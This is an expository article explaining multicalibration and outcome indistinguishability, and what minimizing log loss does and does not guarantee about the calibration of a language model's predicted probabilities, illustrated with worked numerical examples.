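# Multicalibration, outcome indistinguishability and what minimizing log loss guarantees about a language model's probabilities

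## Why is log-loss training expected to give correct probabilities, and where is the gap?

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. After "The capital of Australia is" it might give 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.06 to "Sydney", and spread the remaining 0.04 over tens of thousands of other tokens. Developers train the model on a large body of text, adjusting its parameters to lower the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model trained only this way is called a base model. The chat assistants most people use have been through further training stages, called post-training.

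Many researchers think log-loss training makes a base model's probabilities trustworthy. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on detecting errors from a model's confidence, gives the usual argument that minimizing log loss brings the model's distribution closer to that of the data and so "naturally promotes calibration". Calibration means roughly that events the model gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. There is a good deal of truth in this argument, and two linked theories from theoretical computer science, multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability, address how much. Their rough answer is that training gets average probabilities right on those groups of inputs that a somewhat smaller model could pick out and correct.

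Some safety proposals depend heavily on these probabilities. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat pretrained language models as predictors of the world and hope to get useful work from them by conditioning on well-chosen text, such as an observation of a researcher starting a project. That plan needs the model's probabilities to be good in the chosen contexts, not just on average.

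### Predictors and losses

The theory is simplest for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as rain. Let x be all the information a forecaster has in the morning (air pressure, season, yesterday's weather), and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. A predictor is a function f that turns each x into a probability f(x), say 0.8. The ground truth f*(x) is the real probability of rain given x. If it rains on 70% of all mornings with exactly these readings, f*(x) is 0.7. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that nobody ever sees f*, so the forecaster has only the record of whether it rained.

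A loss function therefore has to score a probability against a yes-or-no outcome. Log loss is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. A forecast of 0.8 has a log loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.22 nats if it rains and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats if it doesn't. Squared loss, the other common choice, is (y − f(x))², which gives 0.04 or 0.64 for the same forecast. The two differ most for confident mistakes. If it rains after a forecast of 0.01, the log loss is 4.6 nats, and it grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero, while squared loss never exceeds 1.

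Log loss and squared loss are both proper, which means that the expected loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected log loss of 0.611 nats, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.765 and reporting 0.5 gives 0.693. The expected squared loss is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. Absolute error, |y − f(x)|, is not proper. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.42 and reporting 1 gives only 0.30, so a forecaster scored on absolute error does best by exaggerating.

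### Why the unrestricted minimum is the truth

The 0.765 nats for the exaggerated forecast split into two parts. Write p for the true probability distribution over outcomes and q for the reported one. Since −ln q = −ln p + ln(p/q), averaging over outcomes from p gives

expected log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p), the entropy, is the average of −ln p. It measures how unpredictable the outcome is even for someone who knows p, so the forecaster cannot reduce it. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p/q), the extra loss from reporting q instead of p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, the entropy is 0.611 and the divergence is 0.154, so the expected log loss is 0.765.

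Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper loss (one minimized in expectation only by the true probability) splits the same way, into an entropy and a divergence that depend on the loss. For squared loss the divergence is (p − q)², and the 0.25 above is an entropy of 0.21 plus a divergence of 0.04.

When the loss is averaged over all inputs x, the entropy part depends only on the true distribution, and the divergence part is zero exactly when f(x) = f*(x) for essentially every x. So minimizing the expected loss over all possible predictors gives the true probabilities, f*.

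The ground truth f* is also calibrated. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability v, a fraction v have outcome 1. For example, it should rain on about sixty of a hundred days with a 60% forecast. This holds for f* because every day to which it gives 60% has a true 60% chance of rain.

Calibration is useful even when a predictor's probabilities are far from the true ones. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a penalty of 0.1 and being caught in the rain without one has a penalty of 0.9, so someone who knows the true chance of rain should carry an umbrella whenever that chance is at least 0.1. Someone with only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule, and their average penalty will match what they expect from the forecasts. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half of all days have a 90% chance of rain and the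 other half 10%, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Log loss is higher for this constant forecast (0.693 nats) than for the true probabilities (0.325 nats).

A language model fits this scheme with little change. The input x is the context, all the text so far, and the outcome is the next token. There are many possible outcomes instead of two, but we can always ask a yes-or-no question about them, such as whether the next token is "Canberra". The log loss of a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) sets out the same identity, entropy plus divergence, for whole texts.

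"Truth" here means the real frequencies of text. If most writers who mention a historical event get its date wrong, the ground truth puts most of its probability on the wrong date, and so does a perfect predictor. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list such errors in the training data among the causes of false statements by base models. The loss alone also doesn't show how far a model is from the truth. An average loss of 2 nats per token could be nearly all entropy or could include a large divergence from the truth. Gopalan and Hu explain that the loss looks the same whether an outcome is random or follows a rule too complex for the predictors under consideration.

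### A minimizer that is not calibrated

Real training searches only a limited class of models, such as all networks with a given number of nodes, and the ground truth need not be in that class. Even the best model in the class can be miscalibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a short counterexample to what it calls a folklore belief, that the best model will be calibrated even if it is not accurate.

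Suppose a fair coin sets y to 0 or 1. If y = 0, a number x is drawn uniformly between −3 and 1. If y = 1, x is drawn uniformly between −1 and 3. Then y must be 0 when x is below −1 and 1 when x is above 1. In between, where half of all cases fall, both values of y are equally likely. So the ground truth, the probability that y = 1 given x, is a step function with values 0, 0.5 and 1.

The model class is logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes with an S-shaped curve, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(ax+b)), whose slope a and offset b are fitted. The true probabilities form a staircase, which no such curve can match, so they lie outside the class. But the class does include a calibrated predictor, because setting a = b = 0 gives a prediction of 0.5 for every x, and y is 1 in exactly half of all cases.

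Minimizing log loss selects a rising curve instead of the flat one. By symmetry the best offset is 0, and solving numerically gives a slope of about 1.45. Because the curve rises steadily, each prediction corresponds to a single x, and the real frequency at that prediction is the true probability at that x. This frequency is 0.5 for predictions between 0.19 and 0.81, 1 for predictions above that range, and 0 for predictions below it. For example, an event predicted at 0.75 happens only half the time. On average, the prediction differs from the real frequency by about 12 percentage points.

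Bröcker's paper contains a finer decomposition that accounts for the choice. The expected loss equals the uncertainty (the entropy of the outcome when one knows only its overall rate), minus the resolution (how much the real frequencies differ between one forecast and another), plus a penalty for miscalibration. In nats:

| Predictor | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Expected log loss |
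|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Best logistic curve | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.078 | 0.424 |
| Ground truth | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 |

The S-curve assigns every x its own value, so it separates likely cases from unlikely ones as well as the true probabilities do. This separation lowers log loss by 0.347 nats, while the error in the values themselves raises it by 0.078 nats. No predictor in this class can separate the cases this well without some miscalibration, but the net effect is still a lower log loss.

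An older version of *Probability calibration*, a page in the user guide of the popular Python library scikit-learn, repeated this belief, saying that logistic regression is well calibrated "by default" because it optimizes log loss directly. The current page says only that logistic regression is more likely to be well calibrated, and notes that the data in its demonstration come from a mechanism that logistic regression can represent. It also warns that a model with a lower loss may be worse calibrated but better at telling cases apart, as happens in the table.

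Błasiok and colleagues' example concerns a class with two parameters, so it doesn't show that large neural networks are badly calibrated. The same paper notes that many modern networks are surprisingly well calibrated although they are far from the ground truth. It also notes that an earlier generation of image classifiers, also trained on log loss, was poorly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues trace this to a different problem, the gap between training data and new data. Those networks fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new data. For a language model that goes through a huge corpus about once, the two losses are close, so it is reasonable to set that problem aside and reason about the expected loss directly.

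### Errors that cancel

Even if a trained model is calibrated, its probabilities can be wrong for nearly every case. Suppose the data is split into two equal halves, A and B, and the outcome occurs 90% of the time in A and 50% of the time in B. A predictor that assigns 0.7 to every case is calibrated, because the outcome occurs in 70% of all cases. But its prediction is 20 percentage points too low in A and 20 points too high in B.

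Errors that cancel across groups are even harder to detect when the groups differ in size. If a group makes up 1% of the data and the predictor is 30 points too high on it, an error of about 0.3 points in the other direction on everything else cancels this out on average, and 0.3 points is too small for an ordinary calibration check to detect. Gopalan and Hu give the medical example of a risk score that is calibrated over the whole population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain history, who are too few to affect the overall result, so the score's overall calibration doesn't help a doctor treating one of them.

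In the half-and-half case, log loss is lower for separate forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 (0.509 nats) than for the constant 0.7 (0.611 nats). Whether training achieves the lower loss depends on the model class. If some predictor in the class can distinguish A from B and adjust its probabilities accordingly, the constant is not the minimizer. Otherwise, the minimizer predicts 0.7 everywhere and is wrong on both halves.

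Logistic regression is a simple example of the same dependence. At the minimum, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the offset b is zero, which happens only when the average prediction equals the average outcome. The scikit-learn page calls this the balance property. The staircase example satisfies it, with both averages at 0.5. But for inputs between 0 and 1, the average prediction is about 0.67 and the real frequency is 0.5, and the class has no parameter that would lower the curve only on that interval.

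Kalai and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language models. They consider all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If the model's total probability for these texts differs from their real share, the loss can be lowered by multiplying their probabilities by a common factor and rescaling so that everything still sums to 1. So a model at a minimum of the loss should have the total right, provided that its class is rich enough to approximate this adjustment. This covers only one total for one set of texts, and even a model that has learned nothing about the language and gives every text the same probability can satisfy it.

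At the other extreme, if the model class contains the ground truth f*, minimizing log loss gives correct probabilities for every group. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, consider that assumption too strong for the classes people train in practice. Many guarantees lie between getting one total right and recovering all of f*. Multicalibration specifies guarantees in this range by requiring calibration on every sufficiently large group in a stated collection. We still need to know which groups log-loss training is guaranteed to calibrate for a model class of a given size.

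## What do multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability require?

Multicalibration checks a predictor with functions called auditors. An auditor c takes an input x and the prediction f(x) and returns a weight between −1 and 1. In the version that Błasiok and colleagues use, a predictor is multicalibrated up to a tolerance γ, for a class C of auditors, if every c in C satisfies

|E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ.

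Here y − f(x) is the error on one case, E is the average over the data distribution, and the auditor's weight determines how much each case counts. Multiaccuracy is the same requirement for auditors whose weights depend only on x. The simplest auditor gives every case weight 1, so it compares the overall frequency of the outcome with the average prediction. Requiring these to match gives the balance property that logistic regression has at the minimum of its loss.

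An auditor can also mark a group by giving weight 1 to the cases in it and 0 to all others. The average then equals the group's share of the data times the gap between the outcome's real frequency and the average prediction in the group. In the earlier example with two equal halves, the outcome occurs 90% of the time in A and 50% in B, and the predictor assigns 0.7 to everything. The auditor that marks A gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the predictor fails for any γ below 0.1. An auditor with weight 1 on A and −1 on B gets 0.2, because the two errors add up instead of cancelling. For a group with 1% of the data, even a gap of 30 percentage points gives only 0.003, so the condition is weaker for small groups.

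For a fixed x, the average of y is f*(x), so we can replace y with f*(x) in the formula. The ground truth f* therefore passes every auditor, with an average of exactly 0. Now suppose C contains every possible function. One of them has weight 1 wherever f is too low and −1 wherever it is too high. For this auditor the average is E|f*(x) − f(x)|, the mean distance from the truth, so only predictors close to f* can pass. The useful classes are smaller than this but not trivial, such as all functions that a network with k nodes can compute.

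### Why auditors need to see the prediction

Suppose a weather service forecasts a 30% chance of rain on half of all days and 70% on the other half, both at the coast and inland. The two regions contribute equally to the data, and it actually rains this often:

| Region | Days with forecast 30% | Days with forecast 70% | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Inland | 10% | 90% | 50% |
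| Both | 30% | 70% | 50% |

The forecasts are calibrated overall, as the bottom row shows, and right on average in each region, as the last column shows. But they are useless at the coast, where it rains half the time whatever the forecast. An auditor that receives only the region can't detect this, because the coastal forecasts are 20 points too low on some days and 20 points too high on others. An auditor that receives only the forecast can't detect it either, because the coastal errors cancel the inland ones. An auditor that receives both can mark the coastal days with a forecast of 70%. These days make up a quarter of the data and their forecasts are 20 points too high, so the average is −0.05.

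Auditors that use both x and f(x) can check calibration inside a group, while multiaccuracy checks only the group's average. Gopalan and Hu show that, over the whole population, the largest value any auditor depending only on f(x) can reach equals the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a prediction and the real frequency at that prediction. The best such auditor has weight 1 at predictions that are too low and −1 at predictions that are too high. If the class also contains auditors that apply such weights inside a group and 0 outside it, multicalibration limits the group's own calibration error. At the coast that error is 0.2 and the region has half the total mass, so the auditor for that group reaches 0.1.

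*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example. Everyone's true probability is 1/2, and the predictor assigns each person either 0 or 1 at random. In any large group that a simple rule can pick out, about half of the predictions are 1, so the average prediction is right and the predictor is multiaccurate. Yet every prediction is off by 1/2. An auditor that marks the people with prediction 1 gets 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 and so detects the error.

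The choice of auditors matters even when they take the prediction as an input. If each auditor could mark only one prediction value, a predictor could spread the cases at random over a hundred values. Each value would cover about 1% of the data, so no auditor could score more than 0.01, however wrong the predictions were. Dwork and colleagues describe this loophole, and their formal definition closes it by limiting the gap itself at every combination of group and value, except those too rare to estimate. The version with weights closes it if the class includes auditors that combine many values at once. Błasiok and colleagues note that earlier versions with weights allowed only products of a function of x and a function of f(x). They let auditors depend on both in any way, because it is natural for an auditing network to take both as inputs.

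### Where the two ideas came from

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, studies a weather forecaster who announces each day the probability of rain for the next day. A critic selects test days by any rule, but must decide on each day the evening before, using only what is known by then, including the forecast. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent must be certain that, if the critic selects infinitely many days, the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero. The critic may not use the day's own weather, since selecting only dry days would make any forecaster look bad. Auditors are under the same restriction, because they receive x and f(x) but never y.

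Dawid's paper also gives an example of an error that shows up only on a well-chosen subset of days. A forecaster treats rain on different days as independent coin tosses and forecasts roughly the share of rainy days so far. If that share converges, the forecasts are calibrated. But suppose it rains on half of all days and on 80% of the days that follow a rainy day. A critic who selects only days after rain will find that it rained on 80% of them, while the forecasts were near 50%.

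The 1982 theorem concerns what forecasters must believe about themselves. Judging forecasts against real weather requires limiting the rules a critic may use to select days, because with hindsight some rule always selects only dry days. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) gives a criterion under which any two sequences of forecasts that pass must agree in the long run. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Vladimir Vovk recalls that the 1985 paper required the critic's rules to be computable instead of specified in advance. This is already a computational limit on the critic, but a very loose one, because a computable rule may take any amount of time.

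Complexity theorists arrived at the same inequality from a different problem, which is how well a simple function can imitate a complicated one. In 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that for any function g with values between 0 and 1, however complex, and any family of tests, there is a simulator h, not much more complex than the tests, for which every test t satisfies

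|E[t(x) · (g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε.

If g is the ground truth and h the predictor, this inequality is multiaccuracy. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) state the equivalence in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* and add that multicalibration is stronger. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan stress that h may be wrong on many inputs. The inequality guarantees that the tests can't separate the inputs on which h is too high from those on which it is too low.

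Multicalibration began as a proposal about fairness. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, imagine a bank whose algorithm gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the algorithm is calibrated on the community, but members who would repay can't get a loan. Checking calibration on a few groups defined by race or gender doesn't help them, and requiring it on every conceivable group would demand perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a limited sample.

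Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always find a set of people who did better than predicted, whether because the algorithm missed something or because those people were lucky. In another example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its two sunny days were as sunny as the other city's and deserved an equally good forecast, but nobody could have picked out those two days in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider only groups that someone could pick out beforehand from the data with a limited amount of computation, for example by a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. They call these groups computationally identifiable and require calibration on all of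 them that are large enough. They also acknowledge a debt to the 2009 paper, since their procedure for the weaker requirement of accurate averages restates one of its proofs.

### A game between a predictor and a tester

Outcome indistinguishability treats a predictor f as a simulator. Given a case x, we can simulate an outcome by tossing a coin that comes up 1 with probability f(x). A distinguisher is a test that takes a case and an outcome, either real or simulated, and outputs 1 or 0. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable up to ε if, for every distinguisher in a stated class, the probability of outputting 1 differs by at most ε between real and simulated outcomes. An output of 1 doesn't mean "real" or "good", and only the difference between the two probabilities, called the advantage, matters.

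Dwork and colleagues illustrate the definition with a medical board that audits a program for estimating patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives patients' files, together with either what really happened or outcomes simulated from the program's estimates. How demanding the audit is depends on what else the board may look at:

| Level | What the board receives besides the file and the outcome |
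|---|---|
| No access | Nothing |
| Sample access | The program's estimate for this patient |
| Oracle access | Estimates for any patients the board asks about |
| Code access | The program's full code |

The first two levels correspond to multiaccuracy and multicalibration, and a short calculation shows why. Write A(x, y, v) for the answer of a distinguisher that sees the case x, the outcome y and the prediction v = f(x). Define

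c(x, v) = A(x, 1, v) − A(x, 0, v),

which measures how the answer changes when the outcome changes from 0 to 1. A real outcome is 1 with probability f*(x), so for a given x the probability of the answer 1 is

f*(x) · A(x, 1, v) + (1 − f*(x)) · A(x, 0, v) = A(x, 0, v) + f*(x) · c(x, v).

For a simulated outcome the same formula holds with f(x) in place of f*(x). Subtracting one from the other leaves c(x, v) · (f*(x) − f(x)). Averaged over x, with y in place of f*(x) again, the difference is

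E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))].

So up to sign, the distinguisher's advantage is the quantity that multicalibration limits, with ε in place of γ. Without access to the prediction, A can't depend on v, so c depends only on x and the condition is multiaccuracy. With sample access, c can depend on both x and v, and the condition is multicalibration. Conversely, an auditor that marks a group corresponds to a distinguisher that answers 1 when the case is in the group and the outcome is 1. An auditor with fractional weights corresponds to a distinguisher that randomizes its answer.

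Dwork and colleagues prove the correspondence for their own definition, which uses averages within each group, so their tolerances also depend on the size of the smallest group. They note that the translation hardly changes the amount of computation, so efficient distinguishers correspond to groups that are efficient to recognize. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, identify the simulators of the 2009 theorem with the predictors at the no-access level. Ordinary calibration also fits this scheme, since Gopalan and Hu show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pair of prediction and outcome has the same distribution for real and simulated outcomes. A test that sees only the prediction and the outcome, and not the case, therefore cannot distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones.

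As a check, suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 if a case is in A with outcome 1 or in B with outcome 0. With real outcomes this happens with probability 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. With outcomes simulated from the constant prediction 0.7, it happens with probability 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. The advantage is 0.20, the same as for the auditor with weights 1 and −1. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) note in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that the advantage never exceeds the average distance between prediction and truth, and that the best distinguisher reaches it. That distance is 0.2 in this example, so no other distinguisher can do better.

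These advantages are for a single case. A tester who receives many cases at once can accumulate small differences, just as many tosses can reveal a slight bias in a coin. Dwork and colleagues show that, at the oracle-access level, if the advantage on one case is at most ε/m, then the advantage on m independent cases is at most ε.

Oracle access is stronger than multicalibration, but only when the board's queries depend on the case at hand. Dwork and colleagues show that if the board queries the program beforehand and keeps only a short summary of the answers, sample access with tests of the same size is just as strong. For queries made after seeing the case, they construct outcomes that depend on counting cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to one another. Counting cliques of one size is hard, but it becomes much easier given the counts for slightly smaller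 cliques. The board can therefore get the smaller counts from the program and use them to check its prediction on the larger problem, without doing most of the computation itself. Under a plausible assumption about how hard clique counting is, no predictor of moderate size passes every check of this kind, whereas at the first two levels a predictor not much larger than the tests can always pass. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores used in court should at least be able to query the program.

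The same distinction applies to language models. Someone who rephrases a prompt and compares the model's probabilities is using oracle access. Consider the group of prompts for which a paraphrase gets a much lower probability. A small auditor given only the original prompt and the model's prediction may be unable to identify this group, in which case multicalibration with respect to small auditors guarantees nothing about it.

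### A predictor that passes every efficient test and is always wrong

Dwork and colleagues use a simple example to show how far a predictor can be from the truth and still be indistinguishable from it. Suppose the outcome is certain in every case, 1 for half of the cases and 0 for the other half, but no efficient procedure can tell from x which half a case belongs to with noticeably better than even odds. The predictor in the example gives every case a probability of 1/2.

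The error y − f(x) is 1/2 on the first half and −1/2 on the second. For any auditor c, the average in the definition is therefore

1/4 × (average of c on the first half − average of c on the second half).

A large value would mean that c tends to be higher on one half than on the other, so c could be used to guess which half a case belongs to. By assumption no efficient c can do that, so the predictor passes every efficient test up to a tiny margin. Giving a test the prediction, query access to the predictor or the predictor's code doesn't help, because each reveals only the number 1/2. The predictor therefore passes at all four levels, although every prediction is wrong by 1/2. Its log loss is 0.693 nats, while the true probabilities have a loss of 0.

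Some cryptographic constructions are believed to behave this way. A pseudorandom function computes a bit from an input and a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the bit easily, but it looks like a coin toss to any efficient observer without the key. The outcome in the hidden halves therefore needn't be complicated, as long as the observer can't find its rule.

A shortage of data can have the same effect even if the observer has unlimited computing power. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) compares two situations with a large number k of equally likely inputs. In the first, every input has a true probability of 1/2. In the second, a coin toss permanently sets each input's probability to 0 or 1. An observer can tell the situations apart only if some input appears twice in the sample, because a repeated input always has the same outcome in the second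 situation but can have different outcomes in the first. Seeing a repeat takes on the order of √k observations, which is about a thousand for a million inputs.

A stronger requirement is that nobody can tell the predicted probabilities from the true ones when seeing either next to the real outcomes. Dwork and colleagues call this prediction indistinguishability and show that it is too demanding, because passing even one simple test, which measures how far the probability is from the outcome, forces the predictor close to the truth whenever the true probabilities are near 0 or 1. In the hidden halves example, this test would immediately distinguish the constant 1/2 from the true probabilities, which always match the outcomes. But nobody can run the test in practice, because nobody observes f*.

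### What an individual probability can mean

When a doctor tells a patient that the chance of surviving five years is 50%, the number may not describe that patient. In the hidden halves example, each patient is certain to survive or certain to die, so 50% describes none of them. A patient belongs to many groups, such as people of the same age or people with the same kind of tumor, and their survival rates differ. Philosophers call the question of which group's rate to use the reference class problem, and it is older than machine learning. Narrowing the group to identical patients doesn't solve it because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, a modern medical file is so detailed that each patient would be the only member of their group.

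Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes two ways to relate individual probabilities to group frequencies. We can try to derive an individual's probability from group frequencies, or we can start with individual probabilities, wherever they come from, and use groups to check them. Multicalibration does the second. If a multicalibrated predictor gives a patient a 50% chance of survival, then in every sufficiently large group that includes the patient and that the auditors can recognize, about half of the members who also received 50% survive. This has to hold for groups defined by age and for groups defined by tumor type, so we don't have to choose between them.

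This improves on using a single reference class, but it is still a statement about groups. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that people infer a rational degree of belief about one person from a group's calibration without arguing for that step. The hidden halves support the objection if one wants the true probability f*(x), since a predictor can be calibrated on every recognizable group and still be wrong about each member. But they don't show that 50% is a bad number to act on, because the doctor can't recognize the halves and so will do no better with another number. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and argues that the reference class problem is not a problem. If we treat probabilities as predictions of models, different models can give the same event different probabilities, and none of these has to be the event's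 real probability.

Calibrated predictors can disagree. Gopalan and Hu remark that one calibrated forecaster may give a 60% chance of rain and another 30% for the same day, because each number is an average over a different set of days. Multicalibration limits such disagreement. Suppose two predictors differ by at least 20 points, in the same direction, on a large group of cases. The real frequency in that group can't match both average predictions, so at least one predictor is wrong there. Anyone who can run both predictors can find the group and check. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) deals with disagreements of this kind. Both predictors can pass only if the auditors can't compute where they disagree. This happens with the hidden halves, where f* and the constant 1/2 pass every efficient test but differ by 1/2 on every case. Under Dawid's 1985 criterion, such disagreements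 disappear in the long run, because a computable rule can select the days on which one computable forecast exceeds the other.

Even then, Dawid's agreed probabilities depend on the information that goes into the forecasts. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about medical and financial data. A genome identifies nearly everyone uniquely but doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan, and a new measurement can reveal a difference that no amount of computation could find in the existing data. If a new blood test separated the patients who will survive from those who won't, the prediction of 50% would fail, even though it had passed every earlier test.

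## Why does an error on a recognizable group mean that the loss can be lowered?

An auditor that detects an error also shows how to correct it. If the predictions in some group are too high on average, lowering them throughout the group reduces the loss. Błasiok and colleagues note in their paper on large neural networks that nearly all earlier multicalibration algorithms rely on a precise version of this fact, the loss-reduction lemma.

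Let β be the average that multicalibration limits,

β = E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))],

and define a patched predictor

h(x) = clip(f(x) + β · c(x, f(x))),

where clip replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. The lemma states that the expected squared loss of h is lower than that of f by at least β².

To prove it, leave out the clipping at first, and write e for the error y − f(x) and c for the auditor's weight on a case. The patch changes the error to e − βc, whose square is

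e² − 2βce + β²c².

Averaged over the data, the first term is the old loss. The second term is −2β², because the average of ce is β by definition. The third is at most β², because c lies between −1 and 1. The loss therefore falls by at least 2β² − β² = β². Clipping can only lower it further, because y is 0 or 1, and moving a prediction from 1.03 to 1, for example, brings it closer to both.

A larger patch than β · c can lower the loss more. If we add s · c instead, the squared loss falls by 2sβ − s²E[c²], which is largest when s = β/E[c²]. For an auditor that marks a group with mass m whose average prediction is off by d, the best patch shifts every prediction in the group by d and lowers the loss by m · d².

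Suppose a group makes up 10% of the data, and a model predicts a probability of 0.7 for every case in it, but the outcome occurs in only 60% of those cases. The auditor that marks the group has β = 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.01, so the lemma's patch lowers the prediction only to 0.69. The best patch lowers it to 0.6, which reduces the average squared loss by 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001.

Lowering the loss can make some predictions in the group worse, because the 60% may itself be an average. If half of the group has a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, moving the prediction from 0.7 to 0.6 still lowers the loss by exactly 0.001, but it makes the prediction worse for the first half.

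### The same patch in log loss

For log loss the argument works on logits. A network that outputs a probability v usually computes a logit t = ln(v/(1 − v)) first and then converts it with the S-shaped curve v = 1/(1 + e^−t). In terms of t, the log loss is ln(1 + e^t) − yt. Its derivative is v − y, so raising the logit slightly lowers the loss at a rate equal to the error y − v. This rate changes slowly, because the slope of the S-curve never exceeds 1/4. Adding s · c to the logits therefore lowers the expected log loss by at least

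sβ − s²E[c²]/8.

Setting s = 4β lowers the loss by at least 2β² nats. No clipping is needed because every logit corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

In the example, the best patch moves the logit from 0.85 to 0.41, and so again changes the probability from 0.7 to 0.6. This lowers the average loss on the group by the divergence between 0.6 and 0.7, which is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.0226 nats. Averaged over all the data, the reduction is 0.0023 nats.

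| | Squared loss | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall that the lemma guarantees | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Actual fall from the lemma's patch | 0.00019 | 0.00038 |
| Fall from the best patch | 0.001 | 0.0023 |

### Patching until no violation remains

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turn this fact into an algorithm. It starts with any predictor, such as 0.5 for every case, and searches the class for an auditor whose average exceeds the tolerance γ in either direction. If it finds one, it applies that auditor's patch and searches again. It stops when no such auditor is left, at which point the predictor is, by definition, multicalibrated up to γ.

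The algorithm must stop, because each patch lowers the squared loss by more than γ². A constant prediction of 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25, and no predictor has a loss below 0, so the algorithm makes fewer than 0.25/γ² patches. For γ = 0.01, the limit is 2,500 patches, however many auditors the class contains.

This argument tracks the loss rather than the number of corrected groups, because a patch on one group can introduce an error in another. Suppose cases are split equally among four sets: those in both A and B, those only in A, those only in B, and those in neither. The outcome has probability 0.9 in the overlap and 0.5 everywhere else, and the predictor starts at 0.5 for every case. Its predictions in A are 0.2 too low on average, so the best patch raises them to 0.7. Adding 0.1 to the predictions in B then corrects the average in B but makes the average in A too high. Repeatedly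 correcting A and B in turn eventually makes both averages right, but the prediction in the overlap settles at about 0.77 instead of 0.9.

Auditors that take the prediction as an input avoid this problem. After the first patch, the cases in B with a prediction of 0.7 are exactly those in the overlap, and raising their predictions by 0.2 makes them correct. The cases in A that still have a prediction of 0.7 are then exactly those outside B, and lowering their predictions by 0.2 corrects them too. The three patches recover the true probabilities, even though the overlap was not one of the groups defined in advance.

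Patching makes the predictor more complicated, since it has to compute every auditor that contributed a patch. Ordinary training searches a class of fixed size, which may not contain the patched predictor.

### Why finding the group is hard

Anyone can check a proposed group by averaging the errors on its members in fresh data, but finding the group is harder. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by the values of four attributes, and a computer can try them all. If a group can depend on any number of attributes, each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored, which gives 3^100 groups, or about 5 × 10^47.

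A faster search has to learn to predict the errors. We can give each case a random label, which is + with probability (1 + y − f(x))/2 and − otherwise. A case with prediction 0.7 gets a + with probability 0.65 if the outcome occurs and 0.15 if it doesn't. An auditor with values 1 and −1, treated as a guess at this label, is right with probability (1 + β)/2. So an auditor that finds a violation guesses the label better than a coin toss, though perhaps only slightly. For example, if the prediction is 0.7 in the group but the outcome occurs 60% of the time, a rule that guesses − inside the group and tosses a coin outside it is right in 50.5% of all cases.

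Theorists call this problem weak agnostic learning. *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (2021) defines it as follows: if some rule in a class agrees with the labels on a fraction (1 + α)/2 of cases, the learner must return a rule that agrees on at least (1 + α′)/2, where α′ is positive but may be smaller than α. The learning is "weak" because a small advantage over chance is enough, and "agnostic" because no rule in the class has to fit the labels perfectly.

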